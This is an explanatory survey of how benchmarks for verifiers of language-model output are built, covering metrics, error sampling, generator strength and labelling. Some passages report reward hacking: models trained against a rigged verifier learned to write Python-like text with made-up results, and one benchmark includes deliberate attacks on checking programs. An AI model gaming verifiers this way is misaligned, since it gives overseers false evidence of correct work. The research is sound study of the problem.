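# Building benchmarks for verifiers of model output: natural errors, written errors and flawed items

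## What a verifier benchmark contains and what makes an error natural

A verifier is a model, a program or a test suite that judges whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. Developers of large language models use verifiers to pick the best of several attempts at a problem and to decide which attempts earn a reward during training. To measure how often verifiers are wrong, researchers run them on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of correct and incorrect solutions, each labeled with the right verdict. The verifier sees the problem and the solution but not the label, and its score depends on how often its verdict matches the label.

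The benchmark's results then depend heavily on which solutions it includes. A verifier might catch nearly every planted mistake and still miss the mistakes that models make when attempting a correct answer. Whether planted mistakes are a fair substitute is an empirical question, but it is easy to confuse because researchers use the word "natural" to mean several different things.

Benchmarks of this kind grew out of work on mathematical reasoning. PRM800K, a dataset from 2023, supplied human labels for the individual steps of model-written solutions. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted only 90 complete solutions in its test data usable for locating errors. Their benchmark, *ProcessBench*, has 3,400 solutions from twelve models. Later benchmarks extend the idea to programs and to agents that use software tools.

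### The kinds of verifier

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) sort verifiers into those that check a final answer, those that run the response, and language models that judge it. The last group is worth splitting into models that return scores and models that return written assessments.

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with a reference answer. Some matchers apply rules, such as string comparison or symbolic algebra. Others are language models trained for the task, such as the one Liu, Liu and colleagues built in *CompassVerifier* (2025). String comparison treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, even though they are the same number. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of rewritten answers that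 were all mathematically identical to the reference. An answer matcher also does not check the reasoning, and this limitation motivates the step-by-step verifier in *OPV* (2025).

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. It is tempting to treat passing the tests as what correctness means, but a suite is a fallible verifier like the rest. The developers of *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of competition programming, accordingly treat each suite as a classifier and measure it on submissions they already know to be correct or incorrect. The audit in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) covered 20,375 human submissions that the official suites of AtCoder, a programming contest site, had accepted. Tests from one coding agent, Codex, exposed bugs in 589 of them, or 2.9%, and the five arms of the audit together put the number at 906 or more. (These are counts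 among accepted programs. They do not give the share of buggy programs that got through, which would require counting the ones the suites caught.)

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. To turn these scores into a verdict, a tester sets a threshold and takes the first step that scores below it as the first error. If no step scores below the threshold, the solution passes. Many PRMs are trained on estimates of how likely a step is to lead to the right final answer. Zheng and colleagues object that models often reach right answers through wrong steps, so these estimates can be poor evidence that a step is valid.

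A critic is a language model that writes an assessment of the solution and ends with a verdict. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, numerical scores fit easily into training algorithms, while written critiques are easier to interpret but may need extra processing before an algorithm can use them.

### The parts of an item

A benchmark item has at least a problem, a solution and a label. Most benchmarks also record the generator, the model that produced the solution. The other fields and the form of the label depend on the kind of verifier. Liu and colleagues test answer matchers, so each of their items includes a reference answer, and the label is "correct", "incorrect" or "invalid". In ProcessBench the label is the number of the earliest wrong step, counting from zero, or −1 if every step is right.

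In one ProcessBench item, the problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, generated the following solution.

- Step 0 recalls that cosine repeats every 360°. This is right.
- Step 1 subtracts 360 from 568 and concludes that cos 568° = cos 208°. Also right.
- Step 2 asserts that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and so turns cos 208° into cos(−28°). The identity is false. The true one has a minus sign: cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ.
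- Step 3 uses the fact that cos(−θ) = cos θ to turn cos(−28°) into cos 28°.

cos 208° is about −0.883 and cos 28° is about +0.883, so the two are not equal. The model needed the identity cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives 360 − 208 = 152. This is in the permitted range, so the right answer is 152.

The label for this item is 2, and a separate field records that the final answer is wrong. Step 3 gets no label. Its trigonometry is correct, but it uses a value that was already wrong. Zheng and colleagues label only the first error because the correctness of later steps is open to dispute.

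Each kind of verifier would treat the item differently. An answer matcher that holds the reference 152 can reject the solution but can't locate the error. A good PRM would score steps 0 and 1 high and step 2 low. In a real transcript, QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model acting as a critic, tried the suspicious identity on θ = 30°, got √3/2 on one side and −√3/2 on the other, and identified step 2 as the error. A test suite has nothing to run here. If the solution had reached 152 through the same false identity, the answer matcher would have accepted it, but the label would still have been 2. Whether a solution counts as incorrect therefore depends on whether the benchmark is about answers or reasoning.

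### Acceptance, detection and two ways to combine them

Two rates describe a verifier that gives yes-or-no verdicts. The acceptance rate, A, is the share of correct solutions that it accepts (the literature calls this the true positive rate, TPR). The detection rate, D, is the share of incorrect solutions that it rejects (the true negative rate, TNR). The common summaries are:

balanced accuracy = (A + D) / 2

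balanced F1 = 2AD / (A + D)

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates, so it falls towards zero when either rate does. Zheng and colleagues call it F1. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of olympiad proofs, adds "balanced" to the name because the usual F1 score combines different quantities.

A verifier that accepts everything accepts all the correct solutions, so A is 100%, and rejects no incorrect ones, so D is 0%. Its balanced accuracy is (100 + 0)/2 = 50%, while its balanced F1 is 2 × 100 × 0/100 = 0. Plain accuracy would be a worse summary than either, because it depends on the share of correct solutions in the benchmark. In ProcessBench, 193 of the 400 solutions to grade-school problems (GSM8K) are correct, so this verifier's accuracy there would be 48%. Only 241 of the 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH are correct, so its accuracy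 there would be 24%.

The table compares three hypothetical verifiers with three real ones. The rates for the real verifiers are those Zheng and colleagues report for the GSM8K part, and the balanced accuracies are calculated from the rates.

| Verifier | Acceptance rate (%) | Detection rate (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Balanced F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
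| Rejects everything | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 100.0 | 7.7 | 53.9 | 14.3 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.8 | 42.5 | 25.2 | 13.1 |
| o1-mini | 97.9 | 88.9 | 93.4 | 93.2 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3-8B get almost the same balanced F1, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passes nearly everything while Llama-3-8B finds fault with nearly everything. Reporting only the combined score hides this difference, which a user would most want to know about. Llama-3-8B's balanced accuracy is only 25%, well below 50%, because ProcessBench counts the rejection of an incorrect solution as a miss unless the verifier also names the right step. "Detection" on ProcessBench is therefore stricter than the definition above.

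Hard2Verify uses the same rule for one of its tasks, on which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has a balanced accuracy of 49.44% and a balanced F1 of 2.50%. These two scores imply underlying rates of roughly 97.6% and 1.3%, but don't determine which is which. Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers on their benchmark mark almost every step as correct, so the 1.3% is presumably the rate of detecting errors.

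Failure in the other direction turns up when models write the verifier as a program. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had 19 models write checking programs for 222 agent tasks, and every model's programs accepted valid solutions less reliably than they rejected invalid ones. Much of this came from programs that rejected every solution they saw. Their summary score is A + D − 100, under which any constant verdict scores 0. (Their benchmark shares a name, and nothing else, with the VerifierBench that Liu and colleagues published for answer matching.)

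### Three senses of "natural"

In the narrowest sense, a natural error is a mistake that a model made while trying to solve the problem, left as the model wrote it, such as the false cosine identity. A written error is a mistake that a person, or a model under instructions, put into a solution on purpose. All 3,427 invalid solutions that Yin and colleagues use are constructed. They consist of partial solutions, near misses, and 798 deliberate attacks on the checking program.

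In a stricter sense, an error mix is natural if the kinds of error occur among the incorrect solutions in the same proportions as in the generator's ordinary output. Selecting solutions based on their content can change these proportions, even if nobody edits the solutions.

In the most demanding sense, a benchmark's problems and solutions are natural if they resemble the target distribution, meaning those the verifier will be used on. Pandit and colleagues shift from the first sense to this one when they say that they neither inject errors nor edit solutions, and that the benchmark is therefore close to what verifiers will encounter "in the wild". Leaving solutions unedited does not by itself make a benchmark resemble the target distribution. Their claim has support because they also chose strong generators and recent olympiad problems, but even then it holds only for verifiers that will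 work on such material.

Many benchmarks are natural only in the first sense. The harder half of *VerifyBench* (2025) began with about 1.45 million completions from 18 open models. Its developers filtered these for difficulty using five strong language models, which left 291 correct completions and 709 wrong ones. No generator produces that mixture, and no ordinary user of a verifier will face a stream of solutions with the easy cases already removed. Liu and colleagues likewise started from over 1.3 million real responses and discarded those on which a panel of smaller models agreed. ProcessBench balances right and wrong final answers, so the proportions among its real solutions are artificial. There are good reasons for all of these choices, since easy cases do little to separate one verifier from another, but the resulting detection rate describes only the selected errors.

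A test set can also be natural in the first two senses but not the third. *OptArgus* (2026) concerns errors in optimisation models, the equations that put a planning problem into a form a solver can handle. It has one test set with injected errors and another that it calls natural. For the natural set, thirteen language models each attempted the same 484 problems, and experts reviewed all 6,292 results. Because every output was kept, the mix of errors is the one those thirteen models produced together. A company that uses only one of them will meet a different mix. Its problems will probably differ too, since harder problems would have taken experts far more work to certify and label for the test set.

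A verifier's score can depend heavily on which model generated the solutions. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that verifiers caught the errors of weak generators more easily than those of strong ones, across mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. A benchmark of unedited solutions from weak models would therefore tend to overstate how well a verifier can check a strong one. One PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, has a balanced F1 of 78.3% on ProcessBench and 37.3% on Hard2Verify. Both benchmarks use unedited solutions, but Hard2Verify has harder problems and stricter grading, so generator strength alone cannot explain the drop.

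### What the verifier is for

The third sense has no content until somebody names a use. Three common ones set quite different targets.

One use of a verifier is best-of-N sampling, in which a generator attempts the same problem N times and the verifier picks the attempt to keep. With the verifier in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), this raised a base model's score from 71.5% to 90.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 23.5% to 33.0% on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of software repairs. The verifier has to tell good attempts from bad ones by the same generator at the same problem, so the fact that attempts at easy problems are usually right doesn't help it choose.

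Training against a verifier is harder to imitate with a fixed set of solutions, because the model changes in response to the verifier. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier rigged to accept any output containing the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, and their true performance collapsed to near zero. The paper also found that performance can collapse even when the rate of false acceptances is very low at the start. A benchmark sampled before training would contain few of the solutions that led to the collapse.

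Training against a flawed verifier does not always make the generator exploit it more. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models for 400 steps against the weak tests of MBPP, a set of basic programming problems. The tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, yet the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow, and final performance on held-out problems was within a fraction of a point of a run with much more thorough tests. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. The paper calls these wrong acceptances "natural false positives", a fourth use of "natural" that describes mistakes by the verifier rather than the generator.

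The remaining use is helping people review output. Zheng and colleagues point to work from 2022 and 2024 in which language models learned to write critiques that assist human evaluators. Here the verifier has to check whatever output the reviewer receives, including problems too hard for the reviewer to check alone. Telling a reviewer only that a ten-step proof is incorrect is of limited help, so locating the error matters more than it does for best-of-N. Each false alarm also wastes the time someone spends finding out that nothing was wrong.

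## Sampling solutions from real models

To collect natural errors, a builder has models attempt problems and keeps the attempts that fail. The builder's choice of problems, models and instructions strongly influences the errors, even though nobody writes them. Most of the evidence on how much these choices matter comes from mathematics, where correctness is easiest to establish.

### Choosing the problems

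The problems must be hard enough for the generators to fail on some of them. If they are too hard, though, the builder runs short of correct solutions and can't measure the acceptance rate.

For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten olympiad-level sources. Of these, 39 come from the 2023 and 2024 shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 12 come from the Putnam, a contest for university students. All 80 became public in July 2024 or later, which lowers the risk that a generator saw a published solution in training and reproduces it, or that a verifier remembers the answer. Verifiers are also less able to rely on memory because 78.5% of the solutions respond to open-ended questions, which often have no short answer.

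A verifier's performance depends on the subject of the problems as well as their difficulty. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had language models check one another's solutions on nine tasks. Filtering out rejected solutions helped more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on tests of factual knowledge. A completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to produce, while checking a fact takes roughly the same knowledge as supplying it. A detection rate measured on mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how well a verifier will do on medical questions.

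### Choosing the generators

A stronger generator makes fewer errors, and different kinds of errors. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, classified the failed proofs of two models on university-level problems. In a strategy error, the model misreads the problem or sets out to prove the wrong thing. Reasoning errors include unjustified leaps, false claims and miscalculations. In an assumption error, the model introduces an unsupported premise or misapplies a theorem, and in a structural error it leaves the argument incomplete or refers wrongly to an earlier step.

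| Kind of error | GPT-5.5, 94 failed proofs (%) | Intern-S2-Preview-35B, 177 failed proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 43.6 | 27.1 |
| Reasoning | 27.7 | 45.8 |
| Assumption | 12.8 | 9.6 |
| Structural | 2.1 | 10.2 |
| Other | 13.8 | 7.3 |

A benchmark built from the weaker model's failures would mostly test whether a verifier can spot a bad deduction. One built from GPT-5.5's failures would more often test whether the verifier notices that the proof is heading in the wrong direction. (An automatic verifier decided which proofs had failed, so the table leaves out any errors it missed.)

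Using several generators reduces the risk that patterns particular to one model dominate the benchmark. ProcessBench used twelve, and Hard2Verify used three: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. But a detection rate pooled over several generators may not describe the verifier's performance on solutions from any one of them. With a fixed labeling budget, using more generators also means fewer solutions from each, which makes the rate for each generator less certain.

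### Prompts, decoding settings and tools

Pandit and colleagues gave all three generators the same prompt, which asked for a detailed, formal proof divided into marked steps, with no other text. This kind of prompt captures errors that survive into a finished write-up, but not the false starts in a model's rough working. It also leaves the division into steps to the generator. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most steps, so it has the most weight in any score that counts steps.

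Temperature, the main decoding setting, controls how randomly a model picks each word. At a low temperature, repeated attempts at a problem are similar and tend to contain the same mistake. A higher temperature should also produce rarer mistakes. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 by default, and Lu and colleagues used 0.7 throughout. Neither group tested how changing the temperature affected the errors, so the size of the effect is unknown.

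The length limit can also change which errors end up in the sample. Lu and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens (word fragments) per output and discarded any output without a marked final answer. This rule excludes outputs where a reasoning model runs out of space on a hard problem, so the sample leans towards problems the model could finish.

Pandit and colleagues turned off web search and code interpreters. A model with an interpreter can check its arithmetic and try small cases, so fewer of its remaining errors are likely to be miscalculations. A model with web search might find the official solution. If the verifier will judge a model that has these tools, the builder should sample with the tools on.

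### How many solutions per problem

Hard2Verify has at most one solution from each generator to each problem. Zhou and colleagues drew 64 solutions per problem from each of 15 models, which comes to more than four million solutions across 4,444 problems. They could collect this many because software compared each final answer with a known one, whereas people had to read every proof in Hard2Verify.

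When labels are expensive, spreading them over many problems is usually better than labeling many solutions to each one. Ten wrong solutions to one problem may all contain the same mistake, in which case they test the verifier little more than a single solution would. However, a benchmark meant to predict best-of-N performance needs several solutions per problem.

### Hard2Verify's labels and results

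Pandit and colleagues started with 240 solutions, one from each of three generators for each of 80 problems. They removed degenerate outputs and solutions made up of a few long, dense steps, which left 200 solutions containing 1,860 steps. The filter removed 8 of the 80 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator, and 32 of the 160 from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or a tenth and a fifth respectively.

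A solution counts as correct only if every step is correct. A step counts as incorrect if it contains a mistake, lacks adequate support or depends on an earlier incorrect step. The instructions to annotators give the example of a solution that claims 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. Both steps count as incorrect, even though 3 + 5 does equal 8.

Pandit and colleagues hired 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review. That comes to 510 hours for 200 solutions, which agrees with the reported total of over 500.

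The annotators marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect. The published rates imply that 42 solutions were entirely correct and 158 were not. That is about five incorrect steps per incorrect solution, but many of these steps follow from an earlier mistake, so the benchmark has far fewer than 780 separate errors.

This table gives the results for seven of the 29 verifiers.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted (%) | Incorrect steps detected (%) | Correct solutions accepted (%) | Incorrect solutions detected (%) |
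|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.35 | 78.72 | 85.71 | 93.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.15 | 78.59 | 80.95 | 90.51 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.54 | 61.67 | 88.10 | 79.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.50 | 43.72 | 97.62 | 58.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.24 | 14.10 | 97.62 | 20.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98.43 | 10.13 | 97.62 | 16.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.50 | 22.14 | 55.56 | 78.05 |

The weak critics, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, score very well on correct steps only because they almost never mark any step as wrong. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a stronger open model, showed the same leniency on a step where Gemini 2.5 Pro stated an identity in general after proving it at a single point. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

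Unlike the others, the PRM in the last row misses most of the incorrect steps but still flags something in most of the incorrect solutions and in nearly half of the correct ones.

Pandit and colleagues also separated the results by generator for three verifiers, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All three had their highest detection rate on Claude Sonnet 4's incorrect steps, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had their lowest on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct, so it supplied 68 of the 158 incorrect solutions. The pooled detection rates are therefore weighted towards the generator whose errors were easiest to catch, and a user who only needs to check Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions would probably see lower rates.

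### Why one verifier's score fell from 78.3% to 37.3%

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B does worse at locating the first error on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues used 100 of their solutions to set the thresholds for PRMs. The published rates are consistent with a test on the other 100, of which 18 were correct and 82 incorrect. If so, the PRM accepted 10 of the 18 correct solutions. It flagged a step in 64 of the 82 incorrect ones, but the first step it flagged was the actual first error in only 23.

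The acceptance rate is very uncertain because there are only 18 correct solutions, but this can't explain the fall. Even if the PRM had accepted all 18, its balanced F1 would have been only 2 × 100 × 28.05/128.05 = 43.8%, so most of the loss comes from failing to locate errors.

Besides the stronger generators, at least three things changed between the two benchmarks:

- The problems became harder. ProcessBench includes grade-school arithmetic, and Hard2Verify has nothing below olympiad level.
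- The share of open-ended questions rose from 10.3% to 78.5%. This may hurt PRMs trained to predict a correct final answer, since many proofs don't have one.
- The grading became stricter. A PRM that passes a poorly supported step and flags a plain mistake further on would get no credit under Hard2Verify's rule. This would produce just the pattern of 41 solutions flagged in the wrong place, although false alarms on earlier steps would produce it too.

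All of these may have contributed to the fall, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed. It would help to change one thing at a time. A researcher could have GPT-5 solve ProcessBench's problems and grade the results by ProcessBench's rule, so that only the generator changes. To isolate the effect of grading, the researcher could regrade ProcessBench's existing solutions by the strict rule.

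Llama-3.3-70B, which had 58.0% on ProcessBench, fell even further because it located the first error in only 2 of the 158 incorrect solutions.

### Separating problem difficulty from generator strength

Zhou and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, which Hard2Verify and ProcessBench can't provide. They had 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each judge solutions from all 15 models, itself included. The study counts a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, even if the reasoning is bad.

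They defined a problem's difficulty as the average share of attempts that succeed across the generators, and sorted the problems into four equal groups. Verifiers accepted more of the correct solutions as problems became easier, but the detection rate showed no consistent trend. The case studies suggest a reason for the higher acceptance. A verifier often solves the problem itself and compares answers. On a hard problem its own answer is likely to be wrong, so it rejects a correct solution that disagrees. Two verifiers that reason at length before answering, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, caught more errors on easier problems, so the lack of a trend in detection may be limited to verifiers that don't reason at length first.

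To study generator strength without testing strong generators only on harder problems, Zhou and colleagues kept the problems on which every generator had produced at least one incorrect solution. They drew one incorrect solution per generator for each problem, repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of the errors from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly every verifier, including the two reasoning models, tended to detect fewer errors from stronger generators. Acceptance rates were mostly above 70% and rose a little with stronger generators.

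The case studies again offer an explanation. Weak generators often contradict themselves, which a verifier can detect. A strong generator may miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the finished solution looks sound.

All generators were given the same problems, which makes this much better evidence than a comparison between benchmarks. Mislabeled solutions could still exaggerate the effect. Suppose the answer checker wrongly marks 1% of correct solutions as incorrect. If a generator is right half the time, about 1% of its solutions marked incorrect would really be correct. If it is right 95% of the time, about 16% would be, and a verifier that rightly accepted them would appear to be missing errors. Wrong reference answers are worse, because no correct solution can match them, so a filter that selects problems every generator gets wrong is likely to keep those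 problems. Zhou and colleagues reduced the checker's mistakes with several backup matchers and two language models. Labeling faults seem unlikely to explain the whole drop from 68% to 17%, but they may explain some of it.

Generator strength also affects how verifiers compare. The gap in error detection between GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B narrowed as the generator became stronger. On natural-language reasoning with the strongest generator in that comparison, Qwen2.5-7B detected more errors than GPT-4o. A benchmark built from weak generators' solutions can therefore rank two verifiers in the wrong order for checking a strong generator's solutions.

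Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter Gemma2-9B's and Gemma2-27B's solutions to fairly easy mathematics problems. The smaller model trailed by 10.3 percentage points before filtering and by 2.5 points afterwards. GPT-4o removed more of the smaller model's errors because they were easier to detect.

### Verifiers that judge their own family

If a verifier has the same blind spots as the generator, its detection rate will depend on which models supplied the errors. Lu and colleagues looked for this effect in 37 models from seven families. They compared three arrangements, in which a model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, or those of other families. (They counted a base model and its further-trained version as different families.)

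Among the 21 models with further training, those that solved more problems accepted more incorrect solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues then used numerical representations of the text to measure how similar two models' solutions were. The more similar the verifier's solutions were to the solver's, the more of the solver's incorrect solutions the verifier accepted, both within and between families.

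The study measures how much a verifier helps by its verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. Suppose a generator is right half the time and a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions. If the verifier detects 70% of errors, then out of 100 solutions it accepts 45 correct and 15 incorrect ones, so 75% of accepted solutions are correct and the gain is 25 points. If the errors come from a model in the verifier's own family and it detects only 40% of them, it accepts 30 incorrect solutions and the gain falls to 10 points. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the models in the study with the strongest reasoning training, gained almost nothing from judging their own solutions.

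One possible reason is that these models check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. If a model has already corrected the errors it can detect, the remaining errors are the ones it is worst at detecting. Errors from a reasoning model would then be an unusually hard test for that model and related models, and a fairer test for others.

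These comparisons don't fully separate family from strength. When a strong model judges other families, many of the generators are weaker than it is. Since strong generators' errors are harder for almost any verifier to catch, some of the apparent family effect may be due to strength. Hard2Verify also found that GPT-5 had more trouble with Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors than with its own, which is a counterexample to the family effect. A cleaner test would have two families of similar strength judge each other's solutions and their own. If each did worse on its own solutions, strength could not be the explanation.

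The safest approach is to draw errors from several model families and report each verifier's detection rate separately for each generator. Otherwise, a verifier may rank low because most of the errors came from its own family.

### Results with 2026 models

The models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer verifiers are better but still often accept incorrect solutions. Kong and colleagues tested eleven verifiers on 888 model-written proofs in a third unrelated benchmark called VerifierBench. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% and rejected 37.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview accepted 94.0% and rejected 49.0%.

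GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of these rejections to excessive penalties for things like conventional omissions and harmless notation.

The verifier gpt-oss-120B detected 79.75% of incorrect solutions in Hard2Verify and 38.7% in VerifierBench. Better generators may partly explain the lower rate, but this comparison has the same weakness as the one with ProcessBench. Kong and colleagues count a proof in VerifierBench as valid if its errors are easy to repair, while Hard2Verify doesn't. They also ran a verifier repeatedly on each proof and kept the proofs on which its verdicts disagreed, so VerifierBench has few easy cases.

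Other 2026 studies test new verifiers on older solutions. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller models on proofs from three existing olympiad datasets. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reuses Hard2Verify's 2025 solutions to test methods built on GPT-5.4-mini. Reusing solutions is a sensible way to compare verifiers, since all of them are tested on the same errors, but it doesn't show how well they would do on proofs by the models people use now.

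*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) covers 21 research-level proofs with expert verdicts. Some of the flawed proofs present false mathematics in a rigorous-looking form, which resembles the consistent but mistaken reasoning that Zhou and colleagues saw in strong generators. These may be early examples of errors to come, but 21 proofs are too few to establish how common such errors are.

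### What to record and when to sample again

A benchmark's errors can become less like those of current models over time, even if its labels remain correct. If the pattern found by Zhou and colleagues continues, an old benchmark will tend to overstate how well a verifier detects a new generator's errors. To judge whether this has happened, later users need to know how the builder obtained the solutions.

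For each solution, the builder should record the exact model version, date, prompt, reasoning setting, temperature, length limit and available tools. The builder should also report how many solutions were sampled from each generator, what share were correct before any selection, and how many were removed for each reason. Without these counts, nobody can tell how filtering changed the mix of errors. The rejected outputs are worth keeping too, since a later builder may want to apply a different filter.

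The record should also include the verifier's prompt, because changing it can shift scores enough that the shift could easily be mistaken for the effect of a new generator. Naik and colleagues found that a strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. On Hard2Verify, asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge every step, instead of naming the first wrong one, raised its balanced F1 for locating errors from 52.46% to 62.78%.

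A builder should consider sampling new solutions whenever the target generator changes, gains tools or is trained further against the verifier. A small sample can show whether the whole benchmark needs to be replaced. Suppose a verifier detects 80% of errors on the old benchmark, and the builder labels new solutions until 50 incorrect ones have been found. If the verifier detects 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the new rate is about 46% to 72%, so the old figure no longer holds. If it detects 35, the interval is about 56% to 81%, so the rate may not have changed.

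*TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, used a small sample of this kind to design the prompt for its verifier. Its developers ran their own solver on tasks outside the benchmark, and experts picked out 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs.

Finding 50 errors takes more labelling time as generators improve. About 21% of Hard2Verify's solutions are correct, and at that rate a builder needs to label about 63 solutions. At Hard2Verify's average of 153 minutes per solution, this takes roughly 160 hours. If the generator is right 90% of the time, the builder needs about 500 solutions and 1,275 hours. Switching to harder problems reduces the total labelling time, but then difficulty and generator strength change together again, which makes any fall in the detection rate hard to interpret. Keeping some of the old problems in the new sample would help to separate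 their effects.

Automatic labels could ease this problem. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a programming language that can check formal proofs, to label the steps of proofs in ordinary language. This produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs without human annotators. According to the paper, the same process can run on longer and harder proofs as the models that write them improve.

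## Labelling which solutions are wrong, and where

Sampled solutions come unlabelled, so the benchmark's builder has to determine which are wrong. Software can check a solution by comparing its final answer with a reference or, if the solution is a program, by running it against tests. Experts can read the solution and mark its first wrong step, or they can grade every step. Only software is cheap enough to label millions of solutions. The four methods can also label the same solution differently, because they examine different parts of it.

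### Matching the final answer

An answer matcher can produce a wrong label even when it works as designed. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, sorts apparent failures by their source. In a model error, the problem and reference are sound and the model's answer is wrong. In a grader error, the model's answer is right but the evaluator rejects it, usually because it uses an equivalent formula or a different convention. In a benchmark error, the problem or its reference solution is defective. A matcher labels all three as incorrect solutions, but a verifier benchmark should give that label only to model errors.

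Benchmarks can contain many errors. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or unphysical. They also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. The answer to one question, about metal fatigue, depended on the maximum number of load cycles assumed. The reference answer used 10⁷, but 10⁶ is equally standard, so a matcher would have marked an answer based on 10⁶ wrong.

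A matcher also ignores the reasoning, and ProcessBench gives the best measurement of how often right answers in mathematics come with wrong steps.

### Running tests

If programs are labelled "correct" when they pass the tests, a buggy program that passes gets the wrong label. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, looked for such labels in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. They submitted model-written programs that had passed its private tests to LeetCode, a programming practice site with its own judge. LeetCode's judge found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

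These are shares of the programs that passed, so, as with the AtCoder audit, they don't give a detection rate. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for hard problems, and every program the tests reject is buggy. If 30 pass and 40% of those are buggy, the tests missed 12 buggy programs and caught 70, a detection rate of 85%. If 80 pass and 40% of those are buggy, the tests missed 32 and caught 20, a detection rate of 38%. Ma and colleagues' introduction gives the two percentages without counts, so their precision is also unclear.

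More tests catch more bugs. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition programming, found that every model's score fell as the number of tests grew. But the gain runs out if the tests resemble one another. Ma and colleagues model this with p, the average chance that one test exposes a bug, and ρ, the average correlation between tests:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

detection rate ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^(effective number of tests)

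With p = 10% and ρ = 0.05, 50 tests are equivalent to 14.5 independent ones and detect 78% of buggy programs, whereas 50 independent tests would detect over 99%. Using 100 tests raises the detection rate to 83%, and it can't exceed 88% however many tests are added. In Ma and colleagues' data, 100 tests with random inputs detected 82.85% of incorrect human submissions to AtCoder, while 50 tests designed around people's correct and incorrect programs detected about 94%.

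Tests also reject programs that work. *GVS5H* (2026), a paper on a method for improving models' code, reports two such faults in LiveCodeBench's evaluator. The evaluator's stand-in for keyboard input mishandled one way of reading lines, and its answer keys stored only one output for problems with several valid ones. A re-run of all the paper's stored programs with these faults corrected revealed 25 more wrongly failed submissions among 11,800 records, or 0.2%, so wrong acceptances look like the larger problem for this benchmark.

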